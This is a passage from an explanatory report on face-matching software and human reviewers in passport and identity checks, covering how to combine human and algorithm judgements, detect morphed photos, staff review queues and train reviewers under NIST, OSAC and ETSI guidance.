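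These tests measured software working alone, so they don't show how many of the remaining fakes a person would catch. The next round will again use genuine and counterfeit documents photographed with smartphones (Singal, 2026, *Inside DHS's RIVR*). It will also include AI-generated documents and deepfakes (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Testing will continue into 2027.

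### When nothing looks wrong

Suppose a reviewer reads, "No blending faults around the eyes, nostrils or hairline." Even if this is true, how much it should reassure the reviewer depends on how often morphs show such faults.

In an invented example, the software finds faults in 60 per cent of careless morphs and, by mistake, in 5 per cent of genuine photographs. It therefore finds none in 40 per cent of careless morphs and 95 per cent of genuine photographs:

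Change in the odds of a careless morph = 40 / 95 ≈ 0.42

A clean result cuts the odds by more than half. But if somebody has retouched a morph so well that the software finds faults in it no more often than in a genuine photograph, the figures are 95 per cent and 95 per cent:

Change in the odds of a careful morph = 95 / 95 = 1

The reviewer now learns nothing from the same sentence, and nothing on the screen shows which calculation applies. The reassurance is least reliable against the most careful attackers. Zhou and colleagues' work on forged faces suggests that this could be common, since many of the known flaws they looked for were not visible in the pictures.

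An explanation of the face match has a similar weakness. It may list the eyes, nose and jaw as closely matching the traveller's. In a morph they often will, because the traveller's face is one of those in the blend. The reviewer then has one explanation for a good match and another for a clean photograph. Both are based on a picture that the attacker prepared, so they support each other less than they seem to.

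Retouching doesn't necessarily make morphs harder for people to spot. In the two-photo task, the professionals in Godage and colleagues' study missed 39.1 per cent of the digital morphs before retouching and 35.4 per cent afterwards. Perhaps they were mostly comparing the two faces and paying little attention to blending faults. If so, an explanation that pointed out where to look for faults could make them less accurate, because they would spend less attention on the comparison and more on the areas the attacker had cleaned up. Nobody seems to have tested this with identity reviewers.

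The reviewer needs evidence, such as a live photograph from the gate, that the applicant couldn't prepare. This is why a live photograph helps detectors so much. Ngan mainly recommends acting earlier, by not letting people submit their own photographs for identity documents. If the passport office takes the picture, the applicant can't submit a morph.

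## How should human and machine judgements be combined?

An organisation can show a reviewer the algorithm's verdict and let the reviewer decide, or it can collect the two judgements separately and combine them by a fixed rule, which is called fusion. Fusion can outperform both the reviewer and the algorithm when they are about equally accurate. But current face algorithms are so much better than most people on ordinary pairs of face images that averaging in a reviewer's opinion would usually make the result worse. The reviewer is more useful on the few pairs where the algorithm is unsure.

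### Why keep the judgements separate?

Suppose an algorithm is right on 95 of 100 cases and a reviewer on 80, and their errors are independent.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 76 | 19 |
| Algorithm wrong | 4 | 1 |

The reviewer and the AI agree on 77 of the 100 cases and are right on 76 of those, or 98.7 per cent. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than either answer alone. If the reviewer had seen the AI's verdicts and followed them all, the two would agree on all 100 cases and be right on 95. The reviewer's answers would add no information, and nobody could tell from the records which cases needed another look.

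In the 23 disagreements, the algorithm is right 19 times and the reviewer four times. An organisation that knew only the yes-or-no answers should always follow the algorithm, and would get those four cases wrong. It could get some of them right if it also knew the reviewer's confidence and the algorithm's score, because a confident reviewer may be right when the score is close to the threshold. Studies of fusion therefore usually collect confidence ratings from people.

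A reviewer who sees the algorithm's verdict could weigh the two opinions in the same way, but people who get this advice are mostly less accurate than the algorithm alone. Bartlett and colleagues note that people are just as inefficient at combining their judgement with a machine's when they search images for a target or estimate numbers.

### Examiners and algorithms in 2018

Researchers had combined the judgements of people and face algorithms since at least 2007. The NIST-led study *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) was the first to do this with professionals. Its 184 participants rated 20 very difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale. Facial examiners had three months and could use their own tools. Their median AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.68 for students. Four algorithms from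 2015 to 2017 scored between 0.68 and 0.96.

The researchers converted each algorithm's scores to the rating scale and averaged them with each person's ratings. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm gave a median AUC of 1.0, better than combining two examiners. Adding either of the two middling algorithms improved an examiner's accuracy about as much as adding a second examiner, while adding the oldest did not improve it. Averaging four examiners' ratings without any algorithm also gave a median of 1.0.

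Phillips and colleagues concluded in 2018 that people and machines have different strengths, so each can make up for some of the other's mistakes. This is plausible, but a median of 1.0 means only that, for at least half of the examiners, averaging their judgements with the algorithm's ranked these 20 pairs perfectly. Eight of the pairs came from a set on which older algorithms had failed, which may have made a human partner look more useful than usual.

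### How much worse than the machine can a person be?

In 2025, Phillips and colleagues tried to predict which people would improve an algorithm's results. They reanalysed answers from 73 people: 27 facial examiners, 32 students and 14 people who had attended a professional meeting on face identification but had no training in it. Participants had spent up to 30 seconds on each of 84 pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person, and rated each pair from 1 (sure they are the same person) to 5 (sure they are different people).

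An openly available algorithm from 2015 judged the same pairs. Its score was a distance between two templates, so a higher number meant less alike. The researchers stretched these scores to fit the range of the human ratings:

scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score) × (highest rating − lowest rating) + lowest rating

If the distances ran from 0.2 to 1.0, a distance of 0.6 would become 0.4 / 0.8 × 4 + 1 = 3, the middle of the scale. For each pair, the researchers averaged the scaled score with one person's rating. They then calculated the AUC of these averages and subtracted the AUC of whichever partner did better alone. A positive difference means fusion helped.

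The benefit of combining judgements shrank as the gap in accuracy between the person and the algorithm grew, with a correlation of −0.90. The same pattern held across all 2,628 possible pairs of people, with a correlation of −0.74. The proximal accuracy rule, as Phillips and colleagues call it, is to combine two judgements only when the judges are about equally accurate.

People can improve on the algorithm's judgements even when they are quite a bit less accurate than it is. The algorithm's AUC was 0.947, and people helped on the whole if theirs was at least 0.855, which is 0.092 lower. Phillips and colleagues used this limit for what they call intelligent fusion, averaging the two judgements when the person met it and otherwise using the algorithm's alone.

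| Arrangement | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Everyone averaged with the algorithm | 0.962 | 0.874 |
| Only people within the limit averaged with it | 0.969 | 0.947 |

Being selective raised the mean by only 0.007 compared with averaging everyone. It mainly protected against weak reviewers, since about a quarter of the people had made the algorithm's results worse.

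The researchers repeated the analysis on the 184 people and the best algorithm from 2018. The limit was now 0.188, about twice the earlier 0.092, so an organisation can't simply adopt the earlier figure. Selective fusion had a mean AUC of 0.975, while averaging everyone gave 0.944, which was lower than the algorithm's own 0.958.

The correlation of −0.90 is also less surprising than it looks. Most people did worse than the algorithm, so the better partner was usually the algorithm, whose AUC was constant. For these people, the correlation mainly shows that less accurate people produce less accurate averages. Phillips and colleagues chose the limit using the same answers that gave the 0.969. An organisation would have to test its reviewers first and apply the limit to new cases, so it should expect a slightly smaller benefit.

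### Why is there a limit at all?

A simple average gives both judges equal weight, however good they are. In the signal detection model, if the two make independent errors and their ratings are equally spread out, the average has this sensitivity:

d' of the average = (d' of the algorithm + d' of the person) / √2

This is higher than the algorithm's own d' only if the person's d' is more than √2 − 1, or about 41 per cent, of the algorithm's. An AUC of 0.947 corresponds to a d' of about 2.3, so a person would need a d' of about 0.95, or an AUC of 0.75. The model therefore predicts a limit of about 0.20 for both tests, which is close to the 0.188 in the second test but about twice the 0.092 in the first. People and the algorithm may have made some of the same errors in the first test, and a correlation of about 0.37 between their errors would be enough to explain the narrower limit.

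In theory, giving the weaker judge less weight would remove the limit, because even a poor second opinion contains some information. But the organisation would need to know each reviewer's accuracy quite precisely to set the weights.

### Averaging four pairs

In this invented example, the algorithm's scores are already on the five-point scale, and any number below 3 counts as "same person".

| Pair | Truth | Algorithm | Reviewer | Average |
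|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same person | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| B | Same person | 3.4 | 1 | 2.2 |
| C | Different people | 3.2 | 2 | 2.6 |
| D | Different people | 4.5 | 4 | 4.25 |

Pair B is a traveller and his old passport photograph. The algorithm narrowly rejects the match, but the reviewer recognises a scar and is certain it is him, so averaging their judgements corrects the algorithm's mistake. Pair C is two lookalikes. The algorithm narrowly decides that they are different people, but the reviewer thinks they are the same person, so averaging turns a correct decision into a wrong one.

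The algorithm and the average each make one mistake. The algorithm would turn away an honest traveller, while the average would let in an impostor. Averaging still raises the AUC from 0.75 to a perfect 1.0, because both same-person pairs now have lower numbers than both different-person pairs. A cut-off of 2.4 would classify all four pairs correctly, but the organisation has to choose its cut-off before it knows the answers.

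### Would it work with a current algorithm?

The 2025 analysis also measured ranking, which is a poor guide to decisions at the strict thresholds that identity checks use. Its 42 different-person pairs are too few to measure a false match rate of one in 10,000. The pairs also included no attempts at deception, such as morphs. A good morph looks like a match to both the reviewer and the algorithm, so averaging their judgements wouldn't expose it.

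The algorithm in the main analysis was also old, dating from 2015. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports that search accuracy in NIST's tests improved by a factor of 20 between 2014 and 2018 alone. That 2015 algorithm appears to be the one that scored 0.68 in the 2018 study and added nothing to an examiner's judgement. It did much better on the 84 pairs, so the gap between a person and an algorithm depends heavily on which pairs they judge.

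Fusion can add almost nothing to a near-perfect algorithm, because AUC can't exceed 1. The most it could have added to the 2015 algorithm's AUC was 0.053, and the most it could add to an AUC of 0.999 is 0.001. Fusion with a weak reviewer's judgements could still make such an algorithm much less accurate.

Edakoth and colleagues give error rates for current algorithms of 1 per cent false non-matches and one false match in a million, or better. In the signal detection model, these rates correspond to a d' of at least 7.1. By the 41 per cent rule, a reviewer would need a d' of about 2.9 for averaging their judgement with the algorithm's to improve on the algorithm alone. The general public's score of 89.9 per cent on the Glasgow test corresponds to a d' of about 2.5, so averaging in an ordinary reviewer's judgement would make the result less accurate. The model is only a rough guide for errors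 this rare, but a moderate inaccuracy in it wouldn't change the conclusion for most reviewers.

The algorithm may rank borderline pairs little better than chance, and then the reviewer can easily be the more accurate judge. The proximal accuracy rule still applies, but for these pairs it may mean using the reviewer's answer alone.

### Judging before the advice appears

An organisation that wants reviewers to make the final decision can still ask for their answer before showing them the AI's verdict. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people in Spain read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a made-up AI system. When the system was wrong, people who judged before seeing its assessment were more accurate than those who saw it first. Agudo and colleagues describe a similar result from an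 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier meals.

Advice can't mislead reviewers who haven't seen it, and an answer given beforehand also records what they thought, including any doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice suspended judgement less often, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more willing to admit doubt, but still less willing than people without advice. A reviewer who sees the AI's "match" before answering may therefore fail to refer a case that needs a specialist.

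Asking reviewers to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice can take time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. Under time pressure, people were faster when the recommendation came first, but they also followed more wrong recommendations. Without time pressure, neither difference appeared. The paper also cites a medical imaging study by Fogliato and colleagues in which the order did not affect the time taken. Committing first may therefore add little time on a quiet day and more when the queue is long, which is also when seeing the advice first does the most harm.

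### Showing advice only on disagreement

Reviewers don't need to see the algorithm's verdict when it matches their own answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this on 86 people in Germany, using an algorithm that was right on 92.5 per cent of face pairs. In one condition, the verdict appeared beside the faces. In another, people answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change. The table shows errors as a share of all decisions.

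| Error | Verdict beside the faces | Verdict only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict after seeing it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the algorithm's mistake independently | – | 1.92% |
| Total | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Showing people the algorithm's verdict only when they disagreed with it gave an accuracy of 93.17 per cent, a tiny improvement on the algorithm alone. The two ways of showing the verdict didn't differ significantly overall. People had to make a second decision on only about 15 per cent of pairs, so this arrangement shouldn't add much work.

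However, warning people when their first answer differed from the algorithm's verdict was significantly worse for catching the algorithm's errors than showing the verdict beside the faces. Out of every 100 wrong verdicts, people independently made the same mistake on about 26, so they saw no warning. On another 12, they answered correctly at first but changed their answer after seeing the verdict. They therefore went wrong on about 38, compared with about 28 when the verdict appeared beside the faces. Kokje and colleagues blame the shared mistakes, but the changed answers also account for much of the difference.

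Letting people choose when to see the verdict didn't improve accuracy either. In another of their experiments, 80 people asked for the verdict on about 27 per cent of pairs. They followed it more often when they had asked for it, presumably because they were unsure, but they missed useful advice on other pairs.

### A blind second reviewer

Another option is to call in a second person who hasn't seen either answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, describe the procedure:

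1. A person and an algorithm judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case independently, and that answer is final.

Suppose each reviewer is right with probability h and the algorithm with probability m, and all their errors are independent. The formula for accuracy simplifies to:

accuracy = h² + 2h(1 − h)m

The result is right if both reviewers would be right, or if the algorithm and exactly one reviewer would be. In the earlier example, with h = 0.80 and m = 0.95, accuracy is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.95 = 94.4 per cent, which is much better than one reviewer but slightly worse than the algorithm alone. The second reviewer would have to judge the 23 in every 100 cases where the first reviewer and the algorithm disagree.

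| Algorithm alone | With reviewers who are 80% accurate | With reviewers who are 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.8% | 97.2% |
| 95% | 94.4% | 98.1% |
| 99% | 95.7% | 98.8% |
| 99.9% | 96.0% | 99.0% |

Letting two reviewers overrule the algorithm when they agree against it helps if their joint odds of being right are higher than the algorithm's. A reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and two such reviewers who independently agree have odds of 16 to 1. An algorithm that is right 95 per cent of the time has odds of 19 to 1, so when these reviewers overrule it, they will be wrong more often than right. Two reviewers who are each right 90 per cent of the time have joint odds of 81 to 1, which is enough to improve on an algorithm that is 95 per cent accurate but not one that is 99 per cent accurate, which has odds of 99 to 1.

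Real data fit this pattern. Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to existing answers from six tasks, including deepfake detection and skin cancer diagnosis. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the algorithm alone on all six tasks.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that the blind procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice on all ten data sets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. When an AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second reviewer sided with the AI in 71 per cent of cases. People who saw the AI's advice after giving a different answer switched to it in only 34 per cent of cases.

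When the AI was wrong, the order reversed, and the blind procedure was about 12 points less accurate than advice. People who saw the AI's advice kept their own right answer in 80 per cent of disagreements, while the blind second reviewer agreed with the first person in only 47 per cent, probably because cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too. A bank that employs reviewers mainly to catch false matches should therefore be cautious about adopting the blind procedure.

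None of the ten tasks involved comparing faces, and no real team used the procedure. The researchers instead combined answers people had given separately. In practice, a second reviewer who receives only disputed cases will know they are disputed and may judge them differently.

The choice of second reviewer also matters. Decisions by people in the least accurate third were 17 points more accurate when someone from the top third broke ties than when the same people saw the AI's advice. A bank with one facial examiner and 20 ordinary reviewers could gain a lot by giving the examiner the disputed cases.

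It could also adjust the algorithm's threshold according to how harmful it is to accept an impostor or reject an honest applicant. At a very strict threshold, the algorithm labels almost every pair "different", so an applicant passes only if both reviewers answer "same". This keeps out more impostors, but also turns away more honest applicants and sends many more cases to the second reviewer.

### Sending each case to the likelier judge

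If the algorithm is almost always right on some cases and often wrong on others, it may be better not to combine the judgements. This invented example divides 1,000 cases by the algorithm's score.

| Score | Cases | Algorithm right | Reviewer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the threshold | 900 | 899 | 810 |
| Near the threshold | 100 | 60 | 75 |

The algorithm alone would be right on 959 cases, and the reviewer alone on 885. If the algorithm decides the 900 clear cases and the reviewer decides the other 100, together they get 974 right, and the reviewer has a tenth of the work. In this example, showing the reviewer the algorithm's verdict on the 100 borderline cases could easily do harm, because the algorithm is wrong on 40 of them.

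Experiments on other tasks support the related rule of showing AI advice only when the AI is more likely than the person to be right. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Noti and Chen, who trained software to predict when this was the case for judgements about whether an offender would commit another crime. Showing the advice only in those cases made people more accurate overall. Ma and colleagues found much the same when people predicted incomes.

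The rule could also depend on the reviewer. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, people who often followed wrong advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. Only those who rarely followed wrong advice were more accurate with help than both people without help and the AI alone. For those who often followed it, the researchers suggest slowing them down by showing the advice only after they have given a first answer.

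For faces, the best evidence comes from Knoche and Rigoll's 2023 experiment, in which people outperformed the algorithms on the pairs where the algorithms were least certain. But a middling score isn't always a good reason to ask a person, because it may come from a blurred picture, and Merino and colleagues found that untrained people often judge blurred pictures worse than an algorithm does. A bank would need to test its reviewers and its algorithm on the same borderline pairs and count sharp and poor pictures separately. If the reviewers in the example were right on only 55 of the 100 borderline cases, the bank would do better to use the algorithm, which was right on 60.

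## How should review roles be set up?

Sending a case to a person helps only if that person can settle it. A first reviewer often has little time and only the two pictures the software has already compared. That may be enough to accept a clear case, but not to accuse anyone of fraud. Doubtful cases should go to someone who can obtain new evidence, such as a photograph the passport office takes itself. Somebody else has to track how often the software and the reviewers are wrong.

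### Four jobs

The table shows one division of work that fits the evidence. No standard prescribes exactly these four jobs, and the times are rough suggestions.

| Job | Question | What they see | Time | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-line reviewer | Is this clearly the same person, with a sound document? | The live picture, the document and any warning | Seconds at a gate, about ten minutes for an alert | Accept, ask for a better picture, or refer |
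| Specialist | What do the features of the two faces support? | The best pictures available, without the applicant's history | Half an hour or more | "Same", "different" or "cannot tell" |
| Investigator | What new evidence would settle the case? | The whole file, including earlier applications | Days | Order new evidence, then accept or refuse |
| Supervisor | How often do the software and the reviewers go wrong? | Records of many cases, and test results | Continuous | Thresholds, staffing and training |

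The first-line reviewer can't refuse anyone in this arrangement, because untrained people, like the volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues, wrongly reject so many genuine pairs. An applicant who is wrongly refused may lose the account or miss the flight, whereas a mistaken referral only delays her. Referrals lengthen the specialist's queue, so the supervisor should watch how many cases each reviewer refers.

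The investigator needs the applicant's history, but the specialist should not see it, because a criminal record strongly affected whom people picked in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* partly combines the two jobs in the trusted referee, who compares faces and may also receive a summary of the fraud checks that the applicant failed. A referee could keep the jobs separate by recording the result of the face comparison before opening the summary.

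At a small bank, one person can do two or three of these jobs, as long as they don't supervise their own decisions.

### One flagged photograph

Ngan and Grother give the fullest public procedure for handling a suspected morph. They mostly don't specify who should take each step, though they note that some cases may need specialists with extra training and access to more systems.

Suppose a woman renews her passport with a photograph she uploaded herself, and a detector that examines single photographs flags it. The first-line reviewer starts by looking for blending faults around the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows. The reviewer also checks the file's metadata, which may record when and where the picture was taken and what software has processed it. A date that contradicts the application would be worth following up, but many files have no metadata, and Ngan and Grother expect a determined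 attacker to edit it. In this case the reviewer finds nothing suspicious, which is only weak evidence that the photograph is genuine.

The office has portraits from the woman's two earlier passports. Software compares the new photograph with each of them, and a specialist looks at features that rarely change, such as scars, moles and the shape of the ears. Both old portraits show a mole on the left cheek that is missing from the new photograph. Blending in a second face could have erased it, but she may also have had it removed or covered it with make-up. Unless the office took the earlier portraits itself, they could be morphs too, and a new morph of the same two people might match them very well.

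The office can also search its whole database for matches to the submitted photograph. In a renewal, a genuine photograph should match the applicant's earlier portraits with very high scores, while a morph should match portraits of one or both of the people in it, with scores that are high but lower than usual. For a first passport, a genuine photograph should match nobody, while a morph may match an accomplice who already has a passport. Many passport offices already own the search software, though each would have to work out from its own pictures which scores count as lower than usual.

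If doubt remains, Ngan and Grother suggest rejecting the application, keeping the file as evidence of possible fraud and requesting a trusted photograph. An official can take the photograph, or a vetted photographer at a post office or town hall can take it and send it straight to the passport office. A photo booth is less secure, but can work if applicants can't tamper with it and it checks that a living person is in front of the camera.

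The new photograph helps the office judge the old one, and the office can also print it in the passport. If it does, the document's security no longer depends on whether the uploaded picture was a morph. The passport shows only the woman, so a second person who resembles the morph but not her can't use it. The office still has to establish that she is the rightful applicant.

Fingerprints can help with that. Some countries store fingerprints or iris images in passports, usually after collecting them in person, so an applicant has little chance to manipulate them. A match would show that the woman is the person who gave the prints, but not that her photograph is genuine, since the rightful holder of a passport could submit a morph and still match her own prints. Fingerprints are more useful at the border, where they could expose the second person in the morph.

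The last step is a visit to a trusted site, where an official takes the applicant's photograph and can check her fingerprints and old passport at the same time. Ngan and Grother acknowledge that this may be costly and inconvenient.

At a border the traveller is already present, so an officer can take a good new photograph at once. The software then computes three similarity scores, shown here with invented values:

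- Passport photo and gate photo: 0.86
- Passport photo and new photo: 0.89
- Gate photo and new photo: 0.97

Ngan and Grother expect the scores to rise in this order. The second score is the important one. If the passport is two years old and genuine pairs of that age usually score about 0.95, then 0.89 is suspiciously low, and the 0.97 suggests that today's pictures aren't the problem. If the passport is nine years old, ageing could explain the same score. An injury or plastic surgery could also explain it.

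### Better evidence or a longer look?

A specialist could spend hours on several of these steps without changing the answer. Inspecting the pictures can show whether the mole is visible, but not why it has gone. A specialist who has compared the features and still can't tell should say so, and the case should then go to the investigator rather than to another specialist with the same pictures.

The evidence an investigator asks for depends on what is in doubt. If a selfie is blurred, the investigator asks for another one. If the bank suspects that somebody injected a video, it needs a visit or other evidence that doesn't pass through the phone's camera, because a second video from the same phone proves little. If an identity card is in doubt, the investigator may need to check with the authority that issued it.

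New evidence also has to be independent of the old. Ngan and Grother describe an agency that runs four checks on an application photo: a database search, a direct comparison with earlier portraits, a single-photo morph detector and a detector that uses the earlier portraits. They suggest that agreement between all four raises the risk enough to require a visit. This is a sensible trigger for a visit, but four positive results are weaker evidence than they appear, because all four checks examine the same submitted photo and two of them rely on the same earlier portraits.

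### How many reviewers does a threshold need?

In the earlier example of a passport office with 100,000 applications and ten morphs, a good detector raised 1,007 alerts. Suppose all those applications arrive in one day and each alert takes ten minutes:

1,007 × 10 minutes = 10,070 minutes ≈ 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts

That assumes nobody takes a break. If each person spends six hours of the shift on alerts, the office needs 28 people.

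The next table shows how the threshold changes the work. Only the 1 per cent row uses a detection rate that NIST measured. The other rates come from the signal detection model, which a real detector may not follow closely.

| Honest photos flagged | Morphs flagged, out of ten | Alerts a day | Hours | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.0 | 2,008 | 335 | 42 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 1,007 | 168 | 21 |
| 0.5% | 6.3 | 506 | 84 | 11 |
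| 0.1% | 4.3 | 104 | 17 | 3 |

Suppose the office has only five reviewers, with 40 hours a day between them, enough for 240 alerts. At the 1 per cent setting, they must either spend less than two and a half minutes on each alert or leave 767 unreviewed every day. If the office raises the threshold until only 240 alerts arrive a day, the detector will flag about five of the ten morphs instead of seven.

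Ngan and Grother recommend something similar where morphs are thought to be rare, with a threshold that keeps false alarms within the team's daily capacity. Where the risk is higher, they suggest a lower threshold and more staff. The danger is that the budget alone determines the threshold. An office that cuts its team from 21 to five and adjusts the detector to match will miss about two more morphs a day, and may not realize it has made that tradeoff. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore see the number of missed morphs alongside the salary costs.

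If the first reviewers were as accurate as the professionals in the 2022 morph study, they would refer about 369 people, nearly all of them honest, for an appointment with an official. At 20 minutes each, those appointments would add 123 hours of work, or more than 15 shifts. An office that plans staff only for the first review will soon have a long waiting list for appointments.

Ngan and Grother suggest a way to reduce alerts without raising the threshold for everyone. E-gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photographs in person. This would remove many false alarms, but only if officials in those countries always follow the rule. All the remaining false alarms would affect travellers from other countries, and the average error rate would not show this.

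### Choosing reviewers

Face-matching tests are a cheap way to find better reviewers, provided an organisation uses more than one. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* reports a correlation of 0.45 between two kinds of test, one with ideal pictures and one with more natural variation. It also describes seven people with extraordinary ability. Three of them beat a control group on one matching test and five beat it on another, but only two beat it on both.

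A correlation of 0.45 is still useful. If scores follow the bell curve, people in the top tenth on one test will average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on the other, which is better than roughly 79 per cent of people. Selecting people this way would therefore improve a team considerably, though some of those selected would be ordinary.

The people best at recognising faces, known as super-recognisers, can equal trained examiners. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 97 per cent on a difficult test of face pairs, compared with 90 per cent for forensic examiners and 82 per cent for students. On a test using candidate lists like those passport officers check, the scores were 76, 69 and 46 per cent, in the same order. The differences between super-recognisers and examiners were not statistically significant, but seven super-recognisers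 were too few for the study to detect a modest difference.

Super-recognisers may be most valuable where time is short. *Selecting police super-recognisers* reports that they were far more accurate than examiners and ordinary participants when everyone had only two seconds to look. A border agency could reasonably assign them to first-line checks and keep examiners for cases that need a documented comparison. However, there is no agreed cut-off for calling someone a super-recogniser, so an agency that advertises for them still has to run its own tests.

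### Does training work?

Training can improve face matching if it teaches people where to look. Towler and colleagues had examiners rate the similarity of 11 features on pairs of faces and found that their ratings of ears and facial marks best predicted the right answer. Novices undervalued both. A course built around those features raised novices' accuracy by 6 per cent, almost half of the examiners' advantage over them, according to *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*. *Face matching and metacognition* describes the course as only 15 slides long, so it takes little effort to give.

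Training reviewers to compare facial features may not help them catch impostors. In an earlier experiment described in *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, people who rated 11 features before deciding became more accurate on same-person pairs but not on different-person pairs. A bank that mainly wants to stop rejecting honest customers would benefit from that. A border agency worried about lookalikes should test its officers on lookalikes before and after the training.

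Selecting talented reviewers and training them are probably complementary. *Information sampling differences supporting superior face identity processing ability* found that super-recognisers and examiners both looked at more of the face than other people did. This gives some reason to train talented people too, though it doesn't show how much they would gain.

Training for morphs has larger effects in the laboratory. In *Detecting morphed passport photos*, people told only to look for pictures that seemed not quite right detected morphs at chance level. *Face morphing attacks* reports that sensitivity (d') in that work rose from 0.56 to 2.69 in one group and from 0.96 to 2.32 in another after participants received some information and tips. Practice with feedback helped further. But these morphs had visible faults, and the same paper warns that an attacker's morphs may be virtually undetectable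 by eye, so an agency should expect much less from its trained staff than those figures suggest. The Norwegian ID Centre offers a course on morphs to government bodies.

Advice for one task may not suit another. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* adapts the feature course to AI-generated faces and ranks the ears first, as the face-matching work did. Ears help reviewers tell two people apart, but they may not help them detect a fake.

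### What professional guidance asks for

OSAC's *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison* (2021), a draft from a US body that develops forensic science standards, defines three roles by task. A facial assessor makes quick comparisons, for example at a port of entry. A facial reviewer usually works through the candidates from a search. A facial examiner makes a rigorous comparison, often for a court. A bank's first-line reviewer would therefore count as an assessor.

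The draft recommends testing people's aptitude before hiring or training them. Assessors who don't use face recognition software need only a general awareness of methods. Those who use it must show they can do the work, and facial reviewers and examiners must keep proving it through regular tests. Supervisors need only an awareness of the tools and processes they supervise, which is too little for someone who has to judge whether a reviewer's errors are acceptable. The draft gives quality checks to a separate technical reviewer with an examiner's training, and a supervisor without that training would need such a reviewer.

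OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison Overview and Methodology Guidelines* (2021) recommends comparing faces feature by feature at every level. It advises against sorting features into types such as "Roman nose", because people sort them differently. Overlaying one picture on another may support the comparison but never replace it. The guide rules out measuring distances and angles on the face, since pose and lens can change them. Examiners should document their reasoning and have a second examiner check it. For facial reviewers, the guide inconsistently treats a second check as standard in one place and occasional in another.

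The method guide has been on OSAC's register of endorsed standards since December 2022. In December 2025, OSAC's *Facial & Iris Identification Subcommittee* page still listed the training guide as under development, along with guides to mentoring and proficiency tests. OSAC's draft mentoring guide calls for supervised casework with documented feedback. Reviewers would then learn whether their decisions were right, which passport officers rarely do.

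### What the identity-proofing standards ask of people

NIST's 2025 guidelines, the current standard in the United States, distinguish a proofing agent, who attends identity checks and makes limited decisions, from a trusted referee, who handles exceptions. Both must learn to compare faces, and their employer must test them every year. The training has to reflect realistic attacks, including impersonation by relatives, twins and other lookalikes. Staff who work by video need good picture quality, high-definition monitors and software for examining images. They must also ask applicants to perform unpredictable actions, such as moving an object between the face and the camera, to make a manipulated video easier to detect.

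NIST sets error limits for face comparison software but no pass mark for people. An organisation could therefore comply by giving its staff an annual test that most of them find easy.

TS 119 461, the counterpart from the European standards body ETSI (2025), covers identity checks for services such as digital signatures. Staff must have training before they compare any faces, and again at least once a year. They must work through a defined list of features, with enough time and in conditions that don't impair their judgement. For document checks, the standard recommends assigning cases to staff at random. It requires them to verify at least three security features, preferably not always the same ones.

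ETSI is more sceptical of people working without software. A remote check can reach only the lower of the standard's two assurance levels if staff inspect a physical document without software, or if an employee alone compares the faces afterwards from a recording. The standard also requires each provider to set goals for false acceptance and false rejection and test its performance against them, even if people make the decisions. This is better than a yearly test of individuals because it covers the whole process, though the provider chooses the goals.

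According to Innovatrics' *ETSI TS 119 461*, the 2025 version of that standard was still current in July 2026, and a successor was in draft. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes the 2025 version the reference standard for certain trust services from August 2027.

### Watching the software and the reviewers

The most direct way to measure reviewers is to put cases with known answers into their queue. These should include fakes, lookalikes that the organisation's own software has wrongly matched, and difficult genuine pairs. Without genuine pairs, a reviewer could score well by rejecting everyone.

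If a reviewer catches about 70 per cent of fakes, the supervisor needs roughly 80 test fakes to measure that rate to within ten percentage points. At ten minutes each, that is more than 13 hours of work per reviewer. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test cases, and if the queue contains many planted fakes, they learn to expect more fraud than there is. That may make them more alert, so their test results could overstate how many fakes they normally catch.

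Overall accuracy is not enough. The supervisor needs two separate rates:

Rescue rate = wrong verdicts the reviewer corrects / all wrong verdicts reviewed

Spoil rate = right verdicts the reviewer overturns / all right verdicts reviewed

Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 test cases in which the software is right 950 times.

| Reviewer | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Final accuracy |
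|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 94.2% |
| B | 5 of 50 | 13 of 950 | 94.2% |

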